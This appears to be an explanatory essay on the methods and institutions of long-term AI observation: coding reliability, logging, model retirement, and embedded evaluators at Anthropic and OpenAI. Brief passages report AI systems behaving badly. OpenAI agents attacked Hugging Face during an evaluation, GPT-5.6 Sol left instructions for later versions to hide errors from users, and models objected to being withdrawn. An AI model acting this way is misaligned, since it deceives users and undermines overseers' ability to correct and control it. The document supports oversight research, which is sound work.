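Before the first session, the observer writes down what would count for and against the hypothesis. They deposit the document somewhere that records the date, such as the Open Science Framework, a public registry. This stops them from picking whichever hypothesis fits the results and presenting it as a prediction, but they can still write a test that is almost impossible to fail.

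*Co-Ontogeny by Archetypal Scaffolding* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) describes four months with Alicia, a personal AI agent that Ouilhet Olmos built and used himself. He argues that he and the agent shaped each other's descriptions of themselves. In his main example, the agent described a new "grammar" as belonging to both of them, and two days later he spoke of the grammar "we're seeking". He commits to revising the theory if, in future studies, people never take up their agent's rewordings. But a single accidental echo would be enough to avoid that revision. If a person echoes 2% of an agent's phrases by accident, the chance of at least one echo in 150 rewordings is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. A stricter test would hide half the rewordings from the person and compare how often they echo the hidden and visible ones.

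During the study, the observer keeps complete logs, including every prompt, the system's instructions, the output of its tools, the model version, the settings and a copy of the memory at the start of each session. Other people can then find leading questions and check whether a change in behaviour coincided with an update. Ouilhet Olmos reports that both of the Claude models behind Alicia received updates during the study, and he asks anyone who repeats it to record the version for every interaction. The observer can also publish a hash of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Others can later use the hash to confirm that a private log is unaltered, but not that it was complete. Even a careful log will lack whatever the provider hides, such as its own instructions to the model.

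The third precaution is to choose by rule which parts of the record to study closely. In 1974 the primatologist Jeanne Altmann criticised the habit of writing down whatever caught the observer's eye, because it fills the notes with conspicuous animals and dramatic events. She recommended rules such as following one animal for a fixed period or recording what every animal is doing at set times. An observer of an AI agent could read ten minutes of the log from a random point in each working day, so that striking behaviour is not overrepresented.

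Time sampling often misses rare events. Ten minutes is about 2% of an eight-hour day. If an agent does something brief and dangerous 20 times in three months, a sample of that size has a 34% chance of including at least one instance. Observers therefore need a second list for striking events, which they should never use to calculate a rate.

Next, people who do not know the hypothesis label the sampled episodes, because someone who expects an agent's reports to become less honest will tend to resolve doubtful cases in that direction. The observer can hide more from these coders by removing dates and mixing in transcripts from fresh instances, though an agent with months of history tends to mention it. Blind coding does not correct a badly chosen category, because every coder will apply it as instructed. AI systems are not a simple substitute for these coders, as the seven chatbots that approved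 the 500-day exchange showed.

After coding, the observer searches for counter-examples so that the argument doesn't rest on favourable cases alone. Suppose the hypothesis is that criticism makes an agent's reports less accurate, and the record contains 12 false reports that followed criticism. Those 12 don't support the hypothesis if criticism came before 60 reports and 28 of the other 140 were also false, because the rate is 20% in both groups. However, people can look only for counter-examples they have thought of, in material that someone recorded. Readers also need to know what the observer left out. For example, Ouilhet Olmos identified eight strong candidates for moments of mutual influence and reports four.

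A second observer requires the most resources of any safeguard, and the study has to include one from the start. Over months, one person's sense of what is normal can shift without their noticing, as happened to Cheng within days. A colleague who keeps separate notes, and writes them before any discussion, gives readers a second account to compare with the first. If the colleague also talks to the system, their messages become part of its history, so it is safer for them only to read. Two observers from the same research group may still share the same mistaken theory, which is one reason to seek checks from outside the group afterwards.

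### What Cohen's kappa measures

When two coders each decide whether the same 200 episodes contain a false report, they will agree on some of them by chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 30 | 15 |
| First coder: no | 15 | 140 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 episodes, or 85%. Each coder answered "yes" 45 times, which is 22.5%. If they had given those answers at random, both would have said "yes" to 0.225² = 5% of episodes and "no" to 0.775² = 60%, so they would have agreed 65% of the time. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the coders covered:

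κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

Percentage agreement overstates the coders' consistency here because most episodes are easy to classify. At least one coder marked 60 episodes as false reports, but both marked only 30 of them. Each coder would still publish the same false-report rate, 22.5%. Two teams can therefore report the same total while disagreeing about which events to count.

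The problem gets worse with rare behaviour, which is often what observers care about. Suppose two coders review 200 episodes. Both say "yes" to 2 and "no" to 190, and they disagree on the other 8, with each coder saying "yes" to 4 of them. They agree 96% of the time, but kappa is only 0.31.

Researchers often set a minimum kappa in advance. Ouilhet Olmos plans independent coding for his follow-up study, with a threshold of 0.6. The 200-episode example would narrowly miss it. Such thresholds are conventions, and kappa has sampling error. If the episodes in the example are independent, the standard error is about 0.07, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.71. Ouilhet Olmos intends to re-code a random tenth of the labels from each person's study. His own record has 144 labelled claims about him, so about 14 would be re-coded. With that few, a kappa of 0.6 would have a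 standard error of roughly 0.15, too large to show whether the coders had met the threshold.

A low kappa also has more than one explanation. The definition may be unclear, in which case the coders can discuss their disagreements, rewrite the definition and label a new set of episodes. Or the behaviour may have no clear boundary, and then no definition will help much.

### Does a single coder need an agreement score?

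Many qualitative researchers would object to using kappa at all. In reflexive thematic analysis, which the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke set out in 2006, a researcher reads the material repeatedly and develops themes from it. Defenders of the method regard the researcher's perspective as part of the analysis. In their view, there is no correct label for a second coder to find, and a high agreement score may show only that the two coders were trained to interpret the material in the same way.

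Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) take this position in *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*. They are a different team from the one that studied GPT-4's decline. For a month they followed Moltbook and similar sites where AI agents post. Many of these agents ran on OpenClaw, a software framework for personal agents. The researchers also took part as owners of agents. They logged notable posts each day, and one coder grouped the posts into themes. They report no agreement score, citing norms in their field, and say they aimed to generate research questions.

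The defence holds for some of their claims and not for others, depending on what each claim requires.

- One theme is that people learn about their own priorities by writing rules for their agents, for example about when an agent should wake its owner. As a way of seeing the material, this needs no agreement score. Readers can judge it by whether it suggests good questions.
- An agent found a malicious add-on disguised as a weather tool, and within 24 hours other agents had built tools to detect such things. This is a claim that something happened. A second coder would add little, but readers need links to the posts, and some evidence that agents wrote them, because people could post through agent accounts.
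- A "large proportion" of agents organised their memory in the same way. This is a claim about quantity, and the choice of method does not exempt it from counting. Someone would have to draw agents at random, define "the same way" and see whether a second person counts the same ones.
- Agents "converged" on that arrangement. This is a claim about cause, and even perfect agreement between coders could not support it.

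Chen and colleagues largely concede the last point. OpenClaw comes with a long-term memory file, daily logs and skill files. This is close to the arrangement they describe, so the agents may have started out alike. Comparing them with agents from a framework with different defaults would test this.

The study's sampling matters as much as its coding. Moltbook alone had 23,980 posts when the researchers collected their data, and they base their themes on "hundreds of posts" from several sites. A second coder who received only the logged posts might agree with every label and still know nothing about the thousands of posts that nobody thought notable enough to log. For claims about how common something is, a random sample would improve the study more than a kappa score for agreement between coders.

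### Transect and AI-assisted reading

Human coders cannot keep up with agents that write millions of words, so researchers increasingly use language models to read the logs. This creates a new problem for anyone checking the results. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs that is meant to make such readings traceable.

Transect numbers each output of an agent as a "turn" and locates everything else by turn number. Some of its scanners copy facts from the log, such as the number of tokens used or when a person sent a message, without calling a model. Others use one or more AI judges to label the agent's activity with categories the researcher has defined. The software stores each judge's answer. In the report, a reader can select a label and go to the turns it describes.

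The demonstration uses a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The run produced about 13 million tokens, including 580 outputs from the main agent. The judge labelled only two of these outputs "Hypothesising". A reader who opens them can see that in both, the agent plans to derive theory for a method it had already proposed and hands the work to a helper agent.

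Pilditch and colleagues offer two explanations for the low number. The agent may have done little thinking about new ideas, or the judge may have missed it. The judge could give each output only one main label, so the label would not record a brief idea in a long debugging message. Someone with the report could re-code the 56 turns labelled "Reflecting" by reading them and checking whether they contain hypotheses. The links to the source make this feasible for a run of this length.

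AI-assisted reading also gives researchers more freedom to choose their result, often without realising it. They decide which model will judge, how to word the categories, whether to label single actions or longer stretches, and which statistics to calculate. Three judges, three wordings, two units and two statistics make 36 possible analyses. A human team that had to relabel 580 outputs would seldom try more than a few. With an AI judge, one analyst could run all 36 and report the most interesting, or stop at the first one that looked right. The stored settings show how the analyst produced the published labels, but not what else they tried. Analysts can limit this freedom by fixing the settings in advance, or by reporting how much the result changes across reasonable alternatives.

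In the demonstration, Claude Opus 4.7, acting as judge, labelled every output five times and gave the same research label all five times for 81.7% of them. Pilditch and colleagues stress that this measures the judge's consistency, not its accuracy. The judge was also the same model as the agent, so the two may miss the same things. Transect can have a model review doubtful labels, but that reviewer sees the original answer, so it is not a blind second coder. The demonstration has no labels from human experts, which would be the obvious way to measure the judge's errors.

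Unless the analyst chooses which attempts at a task to study, Transect takes the earliest successful one, which would hide failures from a study of reliability. Transect can also replace the category names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions. If the labels then change more than they do between ordinary repeats, the judge may have been reacting to a word like "Hypothesising" instead of applying its definition.

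### A replication kit

Transect helps outsiders re-code an existing record, while Ouilhet Olmos wants them to produce new ones. Alicia's software is free for anyone to install. He promises a replication kit with a protocol, data formats, scoring rules, levels of anonymisation and a way to submit results, though later in the paper he gives a web address where the kit already "lives". He also reports registering a study with several participants and four hypotheses, and commits to publishing the results whatever they are.

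No published study by another group appears to have used the kit. The project's front page, My Alicia, invites people to install the software and contribute to it but doesn't mention the kit or anyone else's results. Someone may have tried the kit privately. The paper came out only in May 2026, so a four-month repetition could hardly have appeared before the autumn.

If others do use it, they should watch for results that the software guarantees. Ouilhet Olmos defines the kind of partnership he is studying by six conditions. One is the existence of a document describing the partnership, and the agent writes such a document every Sunday. Another is a shared memory, which the software provides. Anyone who installs Alicia and keeps using it would meet much of the definition within weeks, whatever else happened.

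The proposed variations would be more informative. In one, participants would use the same software without its "archetypes", the named roles that Alicia takes on. Ouilhet Olmos predicts that people would then adopt fewer of the agent's ideas. The comparison could show that this prediction is wrong, and it would not depend on one person's account of their own agent.

Other researchers could also start by re-coding the logged interactions. The main result is that two supportive roles made up 85% of 181 interactions, but the software assigned those roles itself, and a figure in the paper shows 192 events over almost the same dates. Ouilhet Olmos writes that readers can trace his claims to files in the project's public repository. Two coders who had never used Alicia could label a sample of the interactions in a few days and see whether "supportive" describes them.

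### Obstacles

Repeating an observation requires the original model, and companies retire models quickly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies. With only 60 days' notice, a team that began repeating a 90-day observation on the day of the announcement would not finish. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews, and it can retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons.

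Szeider's 2025 study of agents with no task was short and cheap enough for others to repeat, but four of its six models have already been retired or scheduled for shutdown. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and OpenAI plans to shut down o3 and GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Researchers may still have some access after these dates, since Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they run, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

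Kihara's archive of chatbot conversations spans seventeen months, which is longer than some models remain available. For example, Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026, fourteen months after its snapshot date of 29 September 2025.

Even if a model is still available, it may not accept the original settings. Szeider limited the randomness in the models' replies, which researchers usually do with a setting called temperature. Anthropic removed that setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and its newer models had already stopped accepting changes to it. Researchers repeating the study on those models would have to allow for more variation, so they would need more runs.

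Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went further than anything he had seen from other AI companies, but that practical access remained unsolved. OpenAI's published retirement policy covers notice periods and replacements but contains no equivalent promise about weights.

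Preserved weights don't help outsiders who cannot run them. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, but it has kept Claude Opus 3 available since retiring it in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model and researchers can request API access, but the company does not commit to doing the same for other models. It might be cheaper to reopen a retired model for a few weeks when someone wants to check a published result. Neither company offers this as a standard service.

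Retiring a model also makes research on retirement harder to check. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay by Fiora Starlight (2026), reports data from the research group Anima Labs suggesting that newer Claude models object less to being withdrawn than older ones did. The essay opens with a statement from Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had withdrawn five months earlier. A sceptic can re-code the group's transcripts but would need special access to question that model again.

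Researchers can avoid the problem by observing a model they can download and keep. Ai2, a non-profit institute, announced a further week of fully open releases in November 2026. However, the leading companies do not release even their older models this way, partly because they fear competitors would train cheaper copies on them, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A downloadable model may be no substitute for studying a behaviour that only the strongest commercial models show.

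Re-coding requires the transcripts but not the model, and long observations often contain private material. Most of Kihara's archive is closed to readers. Removing names helps, but heavy editing can remove the prompts that cued the system. If the observer has the right to share the record, one compromise is to give an outsider a numbered list of sessions. The outsider picks some at random, reads them in confidence and publishes only the labels. If the observer published hashes during the study, the outsider can also confirm that nobody has altered those sessions since.

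A second person can save time by reading a random sample of the sessions. At ten minutes per session, reading all 1,800 sessions from a 90-day study would take 300 hours, but reading a random 200 would take only 33. Re-running the study can't be shortened this way if the behaviour depends on real users and real events over three months. Researchers can, however, start two or more copies of the system on the first day, each with its own memory. This multiplies the cost of running the system, but the copies all finish at the same time, so the developer can't retire the model between the original run and the repeat.

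Finally, repeating someone else's study brings little recognition. FORRT's *Making Replications Count*, a project with British public funding, responds to the complaint that replications "often go unnoticed" across science by building tools that let readers look up whether anyone has repeated a study. Making a failed repetition easy to find would be especially important for a three-month AI observation, because few teams will have the time or access to the model to attempt another.

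## Who is allowed to observe, and on what terms?

Most people who observe an AI system have only a customer's account with the company that runs it, but a few have much more access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave company laptops, office space and access to its internal systems to six staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. Deeper access lets an observer rule out more possible causes of a change in behaviour, but it comes with more conditions, because the company decides who gets it and has a say in what they publish.

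### Five levels of access

| Observer | Versions | Training | The company's internal use | Other people's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public with a chat account | The product's name, seldom the exact snapshot | No | No | Only those that people publish |
| Researcher with programmatic access | A dated snapshot, if the company offers one | No | No | Only those that people publish |
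| Group running its own deployment | The same, plus its own system's memory and tools | No | No | Those between its own system and that system's users |
| Evaluator with a model before release | The version the company supplies | Usually only what the company describes | Usually only what the company describes | No |
| Evaluator embedded in the company | Released and unreleased models, within the agreed scope | Partly | Partly | Not at Anthropic, which withholds customer data |

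Someone with a chat account can keep a very long record, as the retired audit manager did for 500 days, but seldom knows when the system changes. With programmatic access, a researcher uses their own software to send requests to the model. They write the instructions and can repeat a probe hundreds of times, but the result describes their own set-up and may not match the product most people use.

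A group with its own deployment, such as AI Digest with its AI Village, can also save everything the system remembers and does. This is probably the best of the five positions for following one system over months, and it usually requires no special agreement with the developer. The group still can't tell whether a habit came from training or whether other customers' agents share it.

Developers also let selected outsiders test models before release. Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has given them early checkpoints, which are versions saved during a model's development. Some evaluators also review documents. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. For that review, it received the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and interviewed key employees.

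Pre-release testers have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for GPT-6 Astra and got four, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Even 20 days would reveal little about behaviour that depends on months of saved notes, and an unreleased model has no record of public use to study.

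### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

That month, Anthropic announced its first choice: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's planned work includes adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended. When Anthropic announced the partnership, the two companies had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

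The METR agreement followed on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the team's access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and its model architectures. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

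Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
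| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar rights to the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. A new evaluator therefore has to satisfy the company before it can publish without the company's approval.

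The ban on architecture details will often be harmless for studies of behaviour, but it could cause problems if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Logs of that reasoning would become much less useful, and an evaluator would need to tell readers why. METR could point out the gap in its report but might not be allowed to explain it.

### OpenAI's narrower version

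Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "deep access", which can include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms in more detail.

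- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. This includes failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.
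- Transluce, a non-profit research group, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

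Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack and can speak only to some employees, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", including the attack on Hugging Face, so such a study could have had plenty of material.

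A dispute over three dismissals has made OpenAI's restrictions on conversations with staff more contentious. OpenAI fired three employees in October for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

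Both accounts could be partly true, since a message to an evaluator might also break a rule about sensitive information. Without the messages and the policy, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified. But whichever account is correct, employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs, and may decide not to mention a problem to Apollo.

### Do embedded evaluators observe a system or a company?

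Much of what embedded evaluators can observe is how the company operates. They can find out whether staff acted on a warning, or whether a safeguard described in a published report exists in practice. This work is closer to an anthropologist's study of a workplace than to a record of one AI system over several months.

Some of the work comes close to longitudinal observation. To judge whether models attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo needs evidence of what they did on tasks it did not set. Such evidence can reveal behaviour that a pre-release test would miss. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and an outsider who received only a finished model could not have seen it happen.

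METR's project at OpenAI follows a model while training changes it, which is relevant to Tinbergen's question about how a behaviour develops. If a behaviour persists once it appears, researchers with a series of checkpoints can find when it first appeared by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half must contain the first appearance, and so on. With 64 checkpoints, this takes about six rounds of testing, because 2⁶ = 64.

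Models can also behave during training in ways that leave no obvious trace in the finished product. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, leaving instructions that told later versions of itself to hide errors and unwanted behaviour from users. An outsider with a chat account might notice hidden errors but could not trace them to those instructions.

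### Six people and the bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of procedure, whereas six people will see only part of one company's output. Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, calls the agreement exactly the type of oversight people have asked for.

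Whether six people are enough depends on how often the behaviour they are looking for occurs. If each reads 30 randomly chosen sessions a day for 85 working days, about four months, together they read 15,300 sessions. They would almost certainly see a behaviour that occurs in one session out of 1,000, and they could estimate its rate fairly well. They would have only a 14% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one out of 100,000.

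To find rare incidents, external researchers would have to rely on the company's own monitors to flag suspicious sessions, so checking those monitors may be a better use of their time than reading more logs. Krell's objection is stronger when applied to the company's practices, because nobody can randomly sample decisions that staff made in conversation.

A team that observes only one company also can't tell whether what it sees is unusual. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which might allow comparisons, but it has very different access at the two companies. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so six people make up more than 12% of them.

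The more important difference is legal. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank cannot send them away when they find something embarrassing, but no law requires Anthropic to keep hosting METR.

### Who decides what the public reads?

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the Reuters report did not accurately characterise all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether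 it made major redactions.

The companies want secrecy mainly because an evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival. This is a reasonable fear in a small field where people change jobs often. Another measure under discussion, having employees watch the evaluators at work, might reduce leaks but would also discourage other staff from talking freely.

Information about risk can overlap with trade secrets. For instance, OpenAI's explanation of why GPT-4o became too agreeable included a detail of its training that a competitor might want to know. Without that detail, readers would have known only that the behaviour had changed. Redacting dates or version names would limit a longitudinal study in a similar way.

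In September evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter. According to Reuters, they call for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why time on site matters as much as the right to publish. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had left on schedule, even with full freedom to publish, they would have based their findings on an incomplete record.

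OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting.

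### Money and capture

Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies, and NPR found no mention of this possible conflict of interest in either company's press release. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's evaluators must be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it. Taken literally, the funding condition would exclude Faculty. Anthropic said in its September announcement that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources", according to CNBC.

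*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. The firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud. The paper also mentions less direct pressures, such as evaluators later taking jobs at the companies they assessed.

METR does not accept payment from AI companies. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it depends on the companies for work with unreleased models and free computing power, and it said in a disclosure quoted by NPR that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees.

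Capture is the tendency of inspectors to adopt the outlook of those they inspect. It can happen without money or bad faith, and daily contact may make it more likely. In 2009, a review led by the finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. The lone observers who became attached to a chatbot had a similar problem.

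METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relationships with companies affected the project's design, which let participants withdraw silently. It also says that it had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. The public version omits some details that supported the report's main claims, without any note to readers.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator, so an evaluator does not always lose access after criticising a company publicly. One example can't show how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a major release.

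An unfavourable finding from an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill therefore deserves more weight than a favourable one, because the pressure is mainly towards favourable findings. Rotating some of the evaluator's staff, and having a colleague who never enters the building check the draft, are probably better remedies for capture than shorter visits, and would keep most of the knowledge that a long stay provides. Two days at OpenAI would have been too short to notice or fill the gaps in the transcripts, and a visitor who has just arrived depends more on what the hosts choose to show.

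Independent funding would help, but evaluators also need a right of access that the company cannot withdraw. American national banks pay for their supervision through compulsory fees but can't dismiss an examiner. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license independent verification organisations, partly because evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue could start approving everything. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes such organisations, and California's governor signed two laws on them in September. These measures would make evaluators easier to trust, but licensing alone does not oblige a company to give an evaluator six months of access.

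### Observers without an invitation

In 2024, researchers whom no company had selected could have their accounts suspended or face legal action for studying a model's vulnerabilities. The terms of service of many popular models, including those from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, often prohibited such research, according to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI*. Researchers had no formal way to appeal against a suspension. An open letter that year, presented in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies for legal and technical protection for good-faith research. Speakers at a workshop described by Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, repeated the call that October.

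A "safe harbour" is a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Red teams need it most, because they deliberately provoke the behaviour the terms forbid. Someone who only records ordinary use is less likely to break a rule but has more to lose from a suspension. A red team can usually open another account and repeat the attack. If a company closes an account in the fifth month of an observation, the system's saved memories may disappear with it, and a new account would start without that history. A safe harbour for longitudinal research should therefore also let the researcher export the system's memory and logs before an account closes.

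### The people in the logs

Users have their own claim to confidentiality, separate from the company's. Anthropic withholds customer data from METR, which protects people who never agreed to let a stranger read their conversations. But this also means that even Anthropic's most trusted outside observers can't follow how Claude behaves with customers over months, so they can do little to test whether long use makes people more dependent or reinforces their delusions.

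Removing names protects people less well in a long record than in a short one. Suppose a user lives in a town of 50,000 people, has a job shared by one resident in 200 and has a medical condition that affects one in 20. If these facts are unrelated, only about 12 people fit all three. A single conversation may reveal one of these details, but six months of conversations could easily reveal all of them. The logs may also describe friends, patients or colleagues who don't know the logs exist.

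Researchers can ask users to donate their conversations, but those who agree may be unusual. If 20% of users had become dependent on a chatbot, and 2% of them donated their logs compared with 6% of everyone else, dependent users would make up only about 8% of the donors. Consent is also difficult for groups that run their own agents, because they can inform regular users at the start but not every stranger an agent might contact.

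A technical alternative is to let outsiders analyse data they cannot read. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August test in which AVERI, an institute for AI verification, ran prompts on Google's Gemini. The test used redacted code and hardware checks to hide the prompts from Google and Google's assets from the evaluators, although both sides still had to trust Google for part of the process.

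A similar system might let an outside researcher count false reports in millions of private conversations and receive only the totals. But like a benchmark, the count would miss any behaviour the researcher had not defined beforehand.
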